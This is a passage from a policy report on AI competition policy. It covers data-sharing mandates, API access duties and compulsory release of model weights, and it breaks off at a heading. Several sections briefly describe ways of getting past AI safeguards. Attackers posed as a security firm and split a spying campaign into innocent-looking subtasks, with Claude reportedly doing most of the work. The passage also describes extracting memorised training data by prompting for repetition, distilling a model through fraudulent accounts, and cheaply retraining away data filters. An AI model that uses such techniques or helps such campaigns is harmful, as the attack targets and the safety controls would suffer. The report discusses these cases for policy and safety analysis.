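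If the companies share their data, the second part of the cost disappears and each invests 0.5. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that sharing doesn't reduce the leader's incentive to innovate in the longer game either. Customers get better products, but both companies pay for much of the same research, so the overall effect could be good or bad. Sharing is probably worthwhile when α is high.

For AI models, α is probably modest. Zheng agrees with Korinek and Vipra that user data isn't the main source of improvement, and Google's falling share of API spending also supports this.

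AI products also go out of date quickly, which helps a company that is behind. Prüfer and Schottmüller consider a version in which only a fraction μ of a product's quality survives from one period to the next. They prove that the market still tips if μ(μ + α/2γ) is greater than 1. With the numbers above, μ has to be at least 0.88, so the proof no longer applies if models lose more than about 12% of their quality between rounds of investment.

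The model gives more cause for concern about companies that operate in several markets. Data from one market can make innovation cheaper in another, and Prüfer and Schottmüller give the example of Google using geographical searches to improve Google Maps. Data from a search engine could improve its owner's chatbot in the same way.

### Why companies rarely share voluntarily

Paul de Bijl, an economist at the Dutch competition authority, and Prüfer argued in 2026 that voluntary data pools can't solve this problem. According to PYMNTS's *Economists Say Voluntary Data Sharing Won't Save Competition*, they expect a dominant company to join but contribute old or poor data, since good data would help its rivals. Formulas for dividing the benefits fairly don't work either, because somebody would have to know the value of every possible combination of datasets.

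De Bijl and Prüfer want legal penalties for companies that don't comply. A competition authority would decide who has to share, and a separate public agency would run the system and check that the data is genuine. Both would answer to elected officials and the courts. PYMNTS's *From Tipping to Trustees* (2026) adds that the EU's Digital Markets Act misses companies that are still becoming dominant.

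The first search dataset Google supplied was of little use to rivals, even though Google had a legal duty to supply it, which supports the concern about quality. Rivals would have had even weaker grounds for complaint if the data had come from a voluntary pool.

### When forced sharing harms customers

*Digital Ecosystems and Data Regulation* (Rhodes, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) models a large company that sells products in many markets and faces a different specialist competitor in each. The company can use data from one product to improve the others, as Google can use search and YouTube data to train Gemini. The paper compares three policies: restricting this use of data across markets, making the large company share its data, and letting the specialists pool theirs.

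Without any policy, the large company keeps prices down partly because every extra customer supplies data. If it has to give the data away, much of that advantage goes to its specialist rivals, so it has less reason to attract customers or invest. The specialists' products improve and they invest more, but they also raise their prices. Whether customers gain depends on how well the specialists turn investment into better products.

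In the simplest version, with identical markets, the equations give the large company this share of each:

$$z=\frac{3-\eta_s}{6-\eta_e-\eta_s-2(c_e-c_s)}$$

The large company innovates with efficiency η<sub>e</sub> and the specialists with efficiency η<sub>s</sub>. The data is worth c<sub>e</sub> to the large company's products and c<sub>s</sub> to the specialists' products. Free sharing raises c<sub>s</sub> from zero, and in these examples to no more than c<sub>e</sub>. The table shows calculations for two of Rhodes and colleagues' cases. In the first, the large company is the better innovator (η<sub>e</sub> = 2.25, η<sub>s</sub> = 0.25, c<sub>e</sub> = 0.3). In the second, the specialists are better (η<sub>e</sub> = 0.5, η<sub>s</sub> = 2.75, c<sub>e</sub> = 1.1).

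| | Large company innovates better: no sharing → full sharing | Specialists innovate better: no sharing → full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Large company's market share | 95% → 79% | 45% → 9% |
| Large company's investment in quality | 2.13 → 1.77 | 0.23 → 0.05 |
| Specialists' investment in quality | 0.01 → 0.05 | 1.50 → 2.50 |
| Specialists' price | 0.10 → 0.43 | 1.09 → 1.82 |
| Customers' benefit, above a fixed baseline | 0.56 → 0.23 | 0.37 → 0.54 |

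In the first case, sharing makes the market less concentrated, but customers lose more than half of their benefit. The large company invests less, and the specialists hardly improve their products but can charge four times as much.

Sharing is still better for customers than restricting the large company's use of its data, because it improves the rivals' products instead of making the large company's worse. But data pools can hurt the specialists, because the large company may cut its prices to win their customers, which also leaves the pool with less data.

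Payment can fix the problem with forced sharing, because a large company that earns more when it supplies more useful data has a reason to keep its prices low and attract customers. Rhodes and colleagues show that a regulator can set payments that every specialist is willing to make and that leave customers better off than with no sharing. The EU bases its price for Google's search data on the cost of supplying it, so that price wouldn't provide the same incentive. Toulouse School of Economics' *Should tech giants be forced to share data?* (2026), an interview with Rhodes, warns that paying for data also encourages companies to collect more of it, which reduces privacy.

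These results depend on the model's assumptions. Rhodes and colleagues note that in a simpler model by Kraemer and Shekhar, with one rival and one shared market, customers always gain from forced sharing. Their own model leaves out new companies entering the market, though helping them enter is one of the main reasons for a mandate. If Google is the large company, the specialists include OpenAI and Anthropic, which are good at innovating. But those two already lead the AI market, and a weaker newcomer might use Google's data less effectively.

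### A duty that grows with market share

In *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, Mayer-Schönberger proposes what he calls a progressive data-sharing mandate. Every company above a certain market share, perhaps 10%, would have to share part of the data it uses for machine learning. The larger its market share, the more data it would have to share. The company would remove personal details and supply the data directly through an API, and a regulator would enforce the rules.

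Each recipient would get a different random selection of the data, so the original company would keep an advantage from collecting it, and competitors' systems wouldn't all learn the same errors.

Large companies could also claim data from each other, which would have odd results in AI. Based on Menlo's figures for business API spending, Anthropic (55%) and OpenAI (31%) would have to share data. Google (9%) would receive data from both without having to share its own, despite its dominance in search. A year earlier, Google had 21% and would have had to share too. De Bijl and Prüfer suggest a 30% threshold for financial companies. In AI, that threshold would only just include OpenAI, which could avoid sharing by losing two percentage points of market share.

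### What free data would save a newcomer

Free data from the market leader could save the developer of a small model almost nothing. O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and were trained on text that is free. Training one takes about 19,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) assume a price of $4 an hour in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. At that price, training costs about $76,000, which a new developer would pay with or without a mandate.

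A company that wants to compete with the leaders faces very different costs. On Korinek and Vipra's trend, the computing for one frontier training run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, with computing making up the rest. At 29%, staff would add about $1.6 billion. The table assumes that the newcomer also buys ten text licences at Reddit's price and spends $1 billion on practice tasks.

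| Cost | Without a mandate | With the leader's data free |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for one training run | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Staff | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Text licences | $0.6 billion | $0 |
| Practice tasks | $1.0 billion | $0 |
| Total | $7.0 billion | $5.4 billion |

The newcomer saves 23%, but it must still raise $5.4 billion before it can serve customers. If the mandate doesn't override copyright, the saving falls to 14%, all of it from practice tasks that the leader paid to create. The estimate is rough because staff costs may not have grown as fast as computing costs, but data would have to become several times more expensive to change the conclusion.

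User conversations aren't in the table because they have no market price. Cost savings are a poor measure of their benefit. Conversations would probably be most valuable to a developer that already has a good model and wants to find out where it fails.

### Private conversations and copyrighted works

Language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them word for word. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT, including people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. The queries cost about $200. Removing duplicates from the training data makes memorisation less likely but doesn't prevent it.

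If a leading developer shares its users' conversations, every recipient's model could memorise them and retain them after the recipient deletes the dataset. The EU search decision requires recipients to test for memorisation, but testers can find only the passages they think to look for.

Conversations are also much harder to anonymise than searches. Google has to delete any search that contains a term few people have used. Suppose each word in a text has a 1% chance of being that rare. Under this rule, a five-word search would be kept 95% of the time, but a 500-word conversation only 0.7% of the time. A regulator could require deleting only the rare words, but a long account of someone's divorce or illness may identify that person even without names.

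In November 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, as evidence in a copyright case. The publishers' lawyers and experts must keep the conversations confidential. A data-sharing mandate would give similar records to competitors that want to build products from them.

Copyright would limit what a developer could share. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but that this didn't excuse keeping a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 a book. Giving a competitor a copy of a work is a separate act, which may be illegal even where training on the work is legal. A mandate could avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to share only a list of web addresses with quality scores,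 much as the US judgment against Google does for its index. Recipients would then collect the pages themselves, and some publishers would block them.

### Hazardous data and the filters that remove it

Anyone with a model's weights can train its safeguards away, so some developers remove information about dangerous subjects from its training data before they train it. This leaves less dangerous knowledge in the model for someone to recover.

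O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of models' training data. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of that knowledge, and their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on hazardous text as models with other safeguards. But they could still answer the questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if the user can look up the information.

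Filtering training data seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

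Maiwald and colleagues, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, reported the least encouraging results. They studied models that learn from protein sequences. Such models can help design medicines but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, without affecting its predictions for other proteins. However, most of the decline was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely changed.

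Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the missing sequences, and even the largest model recovered fully for $80 or less of computing. They estimate that someone who has suitable data and knows how to use it could also undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter for less than $100. Computing is therefore too cheap to be much of an obstacle, and the protection depends mainly on how hard the data is to get.

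A duty to share unfiltered training data would remove that obstacle wherever the data isn't already public. Sharing the removed documents as a separate set would be the most dangerous option, because the filter has already isolated the hazardous material. Sharing only filtered data could improve safety, since newcomers would start with a cleaner dataset than they could easily make themselves. But a rule like the EU's, under which rivals should get data matching what Google uses, would favour the unfiltered version. The developer sharing the data could also abuse a safety exception by removing useful biology that a competitor needs, so somebody independent would have to check the filter.

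Much hazardous text is already in published papers, so sharing it would add little risk. The *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data and reviewing the restrictions regularly. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* divides such data into five risk levels. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that the controls could delay urgent research. A sharing mandate would have to exempt the data these controls cover, or the two laws would conflict.

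Dangerous computer security material is harder to filter. These experiments tested biology and medicine, where specialist vocabulary helps identify dangerous material, but code that exploits a software flaw can look much like ordinary code. Practice tasks are a particular concern because tasks that reward a model for breaking into test systems teach it a skill that no single document contains. Companies that build defensive tools would want the same tasks, so a regulator would have to decide which recipients to trust with them.

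## Would a duty to offer API access help rivals, and could misuse still be stopped?

Unlike most training data, access to AI models is already sold openly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let most businesses build products on very capable models through an API and pay by the token. A duty to offer access would change little for those customers. It would matter most to companies that compete with their supplier, because AI developers have cut off several such companies.

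### Customers that lost access

Anthropic cut most of the coding startup Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, although Windsurf was still willing to pay, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave a commercial reason, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", which was reportedly about to buy Windsurf (DevX, *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*). The purchase fell through a month later. Ramzanali and Rajan point to Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, as another motive.

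Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, whose engineers had been using Claude Code. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude* reports that Anthropic called this use a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that it was "industry standard" and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic let OpenAI keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar.

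In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. OpenAI said another of Musk's companies had broken its terms, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect them, but it gave no details of the breach. It set the end date as 12 November, the latest the contract allowed.

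Cursor had alternatives. According to 鲍's *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*, OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic promised extra computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. According to the research firm IDC (2026), Cursor's users could also connect to OpenAI's models with their own API accounts, although Cursor would lose its contractual right to future OpenAI models. IDC expects the withdrawal to help Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

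Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its service to "build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing model. The clause therefore covers both distillation and the quite different activity of selling an application that competes with one of Anthropic's, as nearly every coding tool does. Anthropic still supplies Cursor, so it clearly doesn't enforce the broadest reading against everyone. But a company that builds on Claude can't be sure when Anthropic will start.

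### When the law makes a company supply a rival

Under American law, a company can generally choose its customers. A customer who sues over a refusal must first show that the supplier has monopoly power, which courts rarely find when its market share is below about half. The refusal must then fit a narrow exception based on *Aspen Skiing*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. The owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at full price.

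Courts have since looked for three features of *Aspen Skiing*. The supplier ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, gave up short-term profit to exclude a competitor, and refused to sell the competitor something it sold to other customers. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court placed *Aspen Skiing* near the outer limit of antitrust liability. It warned that forced sharing can discourage investment and that courts are badly placed to set prices.

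Windsurf's case resembles *Aspen Skiing* in that Anthropic gave up a paying customer and went on selling Claude to others. But Anthropic had about 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, by Menlo Ventures' count, and Windsurf could buy models from OpenAI or Google. A court would probably have found that Anthropic lacked monopoly power, which would have been enough to defeat Windsurf's claim.

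EU law also requires the supplier to be dominant, which courts presume from a market share of about 50%. The leading case on refusing a new customer is *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger one's home-delivery network. The claimant has to show that the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the claimant, that the supplier has no objective justification, and that access is indispensable. Access isn't indispensable if a substitute exists, even a less convenient one.

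The EU's highest court made an exception in its 2025 *Android Auto* judgment, after Google refused to let a car-charging app work with its system for car dashboards. The court ruled that a dominant company that built a platform for other businesses to use may have to give them access even if that access isn't indispensable. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible.

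AI developers build their APIs for other businesses, so the exception could apply to them. A claimant would still have to prove dominance and probable harm to competition. Anthropic's 55% share of business API spending in 2026 could support a presumption of dominance if a regulator defined the market that narrowly. It would be harder to show that losing access to one model harms competition when customers can switch as easily as Cursor can.

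The US antitrust inquiries described in *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) concern other layers of the industry, namely Arm's chip designs and Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a leading site for distributing open models.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The closest current precedent is about access to users rather than access to a model. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the API that businesses use to message customers on WhatsApp. The ban applied only where AI was the main service, so an airline could still answer passengers with a chatbot, but OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT. From 15 January 2026, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp in most countries.

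Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for building its assistant into WhatsApp, and in November 2025 it extended the case to the new terms. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that the ban clearly falls under *Android Auto*, because Meta built the API for outside businesses. Meta later exempted users with Italian phone numbers.

Two AI assistant companies, Luzia and Zapia, complained to Brazil's competition authority, CADE. Meta told CADE that chatbots overloaded WhatsApp while their providers paid nothing. Businesses pay to send marketing messages, but they can reply to customers for free for 24 hours after each customer message. Meta offers free replies in the hope that businesses will also send paid messages. A chatbot only replies, so its provider could run an entire service without paying.

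This argument about payment has some force, but Meta's evidence of overload was thin. Meta pointed to three outages without technical proof that chatbots had caused them, according to Gomes (2026), in *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*. Gomes added that Meta had itself encouraged outside developers to bring AI services to its apps. In March 2026, CADE upheld a temporary order to let the chatbots back in.

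Meta did so, but at $0.0625 for each free-form message, according to Blockport's *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil* (2026). At that rate, a provider whose assistant answers someone ten times a day pays Meta $18.75 a month for that user. If each answer uses 1,000 tokens, including earlier messages that the model has to reprocess, Meta's fee is more than 30 times the cost of generating it, which is under $0.002 at the average price of closed models.

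CADE decided in April that the fee broke its order, calling it a "constructive refusal", meaning a price so burdensome that it works like a ban. It upheld a daily fine of 250,000 reais (about $50,000) until Meta complied. Meta said the fee was reasonable and in line with other platforms. On 29 April a federal court in São Paulo suspended the fine and ordered the two sides into conciliation, according to a Meta filing reported in MLex's *Meta says São Paulo court has suspended daily fine over WhatsApp, AI* (2026).

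The European Commission reached a similar view. On 9 June 2026 it gave Meta five working days to restore the old terms, including free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. The EU had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules. Ribera said that without the order the market could tip before the investigation finished (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). Meta objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free what many European businesses pay for (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

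Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments on technical pressure and fees in its full decision, published by late October. The appeal still has some chance of succeeding. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* notes that a court suspended a comparable order against the data company IMS Health in 2001, and the Commission later withdrew it. Steptoe also notes that withdrawing access is easier to challenge legally than refusing it from the start. That gives a cautious company a reason never to open its platform.

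The next table shows why the same reasoning is harder to apply to AI models.

| Question | WhatsApp | A leading AI model's API |
|---|---|---|
| Is the supplier dominant? | Yes, on both authorities' provisional view | Perhaps, if the market is only business API spending |
| Can a rival manage without it? | It can use its own app, but the complainants say 99% of Brazilian smartphone owners have WhatsApp | Usually, by switching to another model |
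| Did the supplier withdraw access it had given? | Yes | Yes, from Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor |
| Does the supplier sell a competing product? | Meta AI | Claude Code, Codex and others |

### What a new duty would add

Competition law would rarely help a company like Windsurf, so advocates want a separate rule. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a rule against unreasonable discrimination that wouldn't require proof that a model is indispensable. A startup could then raise money without having to convince investors that its supplier will never become its competitor.

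Such a rule would have to cover more than the right to buy access. A developer can give its own tools a new model weeks before rivals get it, answer its own tools' requests faster or limit how many requests rivals send. It can also retire the version that an application depends on. According to Brookings, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how they connected to GPT-3.5. A fixed notice period would be simple to enforce. Windsurf got less than five days' notice, while Cursor got about eleven weeks.

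An API duty would still leave these companies dependent on the developer. Broadband companies that resold BT's connections were similarly dependent because they could compete on price but not on the quality of the line. If a hundred coding tools run on Claude, customers have more choice of tools, but Anthropic's share of model spending stays the same or rises. A government that wanted more model developers could let the entitlement shrink over time, like the cap on Google's search syndication. But a coding startup probably still couldn't afford to develop its own frontier model by the time the entitlement ended.

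### Price squeezes and fair prices

A supplier can obey a duty to sell and still drive out a rival through a price squeeze, which means setting its wholesale price too close to its retail price for the rival to make a profit. For example, a developer might charge $30 a month for the API use that a typical programmer needs, and sell its own coding tool for $35.

| Per customer, per month | Developer's own tool | Rival's tool |
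|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $12 (actual cost) | $30 (API price) |
| Other costs of the tool | $10 | $10 |
| Price to the customer | $35 | $35 |
| Profit before training costs | $13 | −$5 |

The rival's tool costs no more to build or sell, but it loses $5 on every customer. The test under EU law is whether the developer's own tool could make a profit if it had to pay the API price. Here it couldn't, so a dominant developer might be breaking the law. By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in *linkLine* (2009) that such a price squeeze is legal if the supplier has no duty to sell to the rival and its retail price isn't below cost.

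A mandate with FRAND terms could use several pricing rules, with different outcomes. One sets the API price at the retail price minus the costs the developer avoids when a rival serves the customer, which gives $25 ($35 − $10). The rival breaks even, and the developer earns the same $13 whoever wins the customer, so it has less reason to discriminate. But customers still pay $35.

Another rule bases the API price on the developer's costs. If serving each customer costs $12 and each customer's share of training is $8, the API price is $20 plus a return on investment. The rival could then sell its tool for a little over $30, which would push the developer to cut its own price. An API price of $12 would help customers even more for a while, but API sales would contribute nothing to training the next model.

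The cost rule depends on that $8, which is very hard to calculate. The regulator has to predict how many customers a model will have before a better one replaces it, and decide who pays for failed training runs. Copper telephone lines stayed in use for decades, so a regulator had time to correct a bad estimate, but a frontier model may be out of date before the first review.

A regulator needs less information to enforce a ban on squeezes, because it only has to compare two published prices and an estimate of the tool's other costs. The ban seems the more practical first step, though it protects rivals better than it lowers prices. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) goes further and proposes separating a dominant company's businesses where necessary. A developer that couldn't own a coding tool would have no reason to squeeze the toolmakers that buy access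 from it, but it would also lose what it learns from running one.

### What the provider can still control

A duty to offer API access leaves the model on the provider's servers, so in principle the provider can still refuse requests, spot suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can also check who customers are before selling them access. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began asking organisations for government identification before they could use some of its most advanced models. Programs called classifiers can scan requests and answers for signs of danger, and the provider can add new safeguards for all users at once.

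These controls have caught serious misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. In September it detected a spying campaign against about 30 targets and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work in the campaign. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banned the accounts as it found them and warned the targets.

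In the spying case, the attackers got past the controls by claiming to work for a security company and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. They broke into a few of the targets before Anthropic stopped them. Users who are refused can also go elsewhere. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later came back with reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

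The providers reported all these cases themselves, and nobody can count the misuse they missed. The cases do show that a provider can find an attacker, cut off access and pass on what it learned.

A badly written mandate could weaken these controls in at least two ways. The first is resale. If a company has a right to buy access and offer it to its own customers, the provider may see those customers' requests but not who is making them. To stop one user, it might have to cut off a whole application, including thousands of innocent customers. The mandate could require resellers to check their users and attach a scrambled identifier to each request, so that the provider can block one person without learning their name.

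The other problem is equal treatment. Some trusted business customers have agreements that the provider won't store their requests. If a non-discrimination rule entitled every customer to those terms, investigators would lose the records they need to spot an attack spread over several weeks. To prevent this, the law would have to treat the risk a customer poses as a legitimate reason for different terms.

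### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, collecting more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like an ordinary customer's.

Even a collection of that size would cost very little compared with a frontier training run, which costs billions of dollars. If each exchange used 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or $480,000 at $15 per million, which is far above the average price. The competitor would still need a good model to start from and the computing power to train it, and it would copy only the skills its questions bring out. But for a developer that is slightly behind, distillation could do more to close the gap than anything else in an API mandate.

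A model distilled from Claude may learn to write good code without learning to refuse the requests that Claude refuses. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and use those skills without Anthropic's identity checks and monitoring. A duty to allow unlimited distillation would therefore eventually create much of the same risk as releasing Claude's own weights.

A mandate could split Anthropic's clause in two, letting providers forbid training on their models' outputs but not refuse a company simply because its application competes with theirs. This rule would have helped Windsurf but not DeepSeek. It would do little for competition between model developers, and providers could still use accusations of distillation as an excuse to refuse unwelcome customers. They should have to show evidence, such as request patterns that don't fit the customer's product.

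### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because of its hacking ability. It instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The partners included Google, Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

The safety argument was strong, because a model that helps a bank find a flaw can also help a criminal exploit it, and defenders need time to repair it. But the arrangement also gave the partners an advantage. A security company with Mythos could offer its customers a better service than one without it, and Anthropic chose which companies got access.

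An outside review by Epoch AI in June found that Mythos was a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The review therefore supports Anthropic's decision mainly because of the risk from exploiting flaws, which is the part of the work that most interests attackers.

Anthropic also gave early access to Google, one of its main competitors, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to hold competitors back. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Excluded companies therefore waited about two months for a comparable model. If Anthropic had been required to supply everyone immediately, defenders would have had no head start on attackers.

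### Telling a safety refusal from an exclusionary one

A developer may refuse API access for safety reasons, to exclude a rival, or both, and these refusals can look the same to an outsider. A regulator would do better to examine the developer's conduct than to guess its motives.

| Refusal | Supplier's reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | It would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI | The reported takeover; no safety risk cited | Anthropic sold a competing tool |
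| Cursor | SpaceX might break OpenAI's terms | An earlier breach, which OpenAI didn't describe | OpenAI sold a competing tool |
| WhatsApp | Chatbots overloaded the system | Three outages with no proven link | Meta AI stayed on WhatsApp |
| Mythos | The model could help hackers | Epoch AI's review; access for a competitor | Anthropic chose the partners itself |

If a developer refuses to sell access because a capability is too dangerous, it should also keep that capability out of its own public products, or show that those products have safeguards the customer couldn't match. If it refuses because the customer is dangerous, it should be able to point to specific evidence, such as a failed identity check or suspicious requests, and not just the fact that the customer has become a competitor's subsidiary.

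The regulator should then ask whether a milder measure would work. OpenAI kept its access to Claude for safety evaluations, so Anthropic evidently didn't consider all access dangerous. Stricter logging, a lower request limit or a version that refuses hacking tasks might deal with a risk without cutting a company off. For restricted models like Mythos, the developer could publish its entry criteria in advance and let an independent body hear appeals from rejected companies. A small security firm could then qualify by showing that it protects its systems well, even without a relationship with Anthropic.

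A duty to offer access also needs a default for the period while the regulator investigates. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission restored access first because a chatbot company could go out of business before the final decision. The same default would suit a customer like Windsurf that loses a model already on general sale, since a few more months of access add almost no danger. It would be reckless for a new capability that could help someone attack a hospital. In that case, the developer should be able to refuse access immediately, but should have to give the regulator its test results within days and face a penalty if the safety claim was a pretext.

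## What would compulsory release of model weights change?

No government appears to have required AI developers to publish their model weights, or formally proposed doing so. The clearest call for such a law comes from an engineer's blog post, *An open letter to Dario*, in which Gold (2026) asks Anthropic's chief executive to support a rule that any model a company offers to the public must be open-weight. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of its Fable model on the day of its release, and OpenAI would have to do the same for Astra. Gold argues that the leading developers help write every other kind of AI regulation and end up protected by it.

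*Position* (2025) proposes a milder rule that would require frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models after a delay. The rule is mainly meant to let outsiders do safety research.

Governments have been more interested in restricting open weights than in compelling their release. The Trump administration considered limits in July 2026, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Lambert and Xu had already argued against a ban in June, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026).

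Evidence on compulsory release therefore has to come from developers that chose to publish their weights, and their models have usually been somewhat worse than the best closed ones.

### How good and how cheap open-weight models are

On most measures from 2026, the best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier.

| What the test measures | Lag behind closed models | Date of finding |
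|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Single hacking tasks (AISI) | 4–5 months | July 2026 |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | Nearly 7 months | July 2026 |
| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

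The hacking figures for July are from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The others are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The true gap between open and closed models may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that outside hosts may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) finds closed models more robust than open models with similar scores.

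Even so, open-weight models are now good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

They are also much cheaper. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

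Estimates of how much people use open-weight models depend on which users are included. These models handled 19% of business usage in Menlo Ventures' survey, but 56% of the tokens that passed through Vercel's AI Gateway in August 2026, according to Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Vercel's gateway lets software developers switch between many companies' models, so customers who shop around have more reason to use it than a business that buys only from Anthropic.

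The average price per token on the gateway fell by 23.2%, but providers may not have cut their prices. If customers move 40% of their tokens from a model priced at $0.70 per million to one priced at $0.13, their average price falls by about a third even though neither model's price changes.

### What open weights have done to concentration

The market can look very competitive when measured by tokens. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's customers used 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5–11 October 2026. The leading model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, had 24%, and the next four, all from different Chinese companies, had 5–7% each. Counting each model as a separate competitor gives an HHI of 710–960, far below the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market. The true figure is higher because some developers have several models on the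 list. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Chinese models still had more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in late November. However, not every Chinese model is open-weight.

Business API sales have an HHI above 4,000 when measured by spending, and the three largest developers' share rose in the same year that open models improved so much. Voluntary release has therefore not stopped revenue from concentrating, though it may have slowed the process, since customers with no cheap alternative might have paid the leaders even more.

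Compulsory release would go further because it would include the leaders' own best models. Any company with enough chips could then sell access to Claude or GPT, and competition between these hosts would push the price towards the cost of running the model. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose much of their power over prices. But the companies best placed to host the models are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together already have 61% of the cloud market.

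Chipmakers could gain even more. A customer might pay $100 for an AI service, with $50 covering chips and electricity and $50 going to the model's developer. If the weights become free and competition cuts the price to $50, the customer may buy twice as much. She would still spend $100, but all of it would pay for chips and electricity.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

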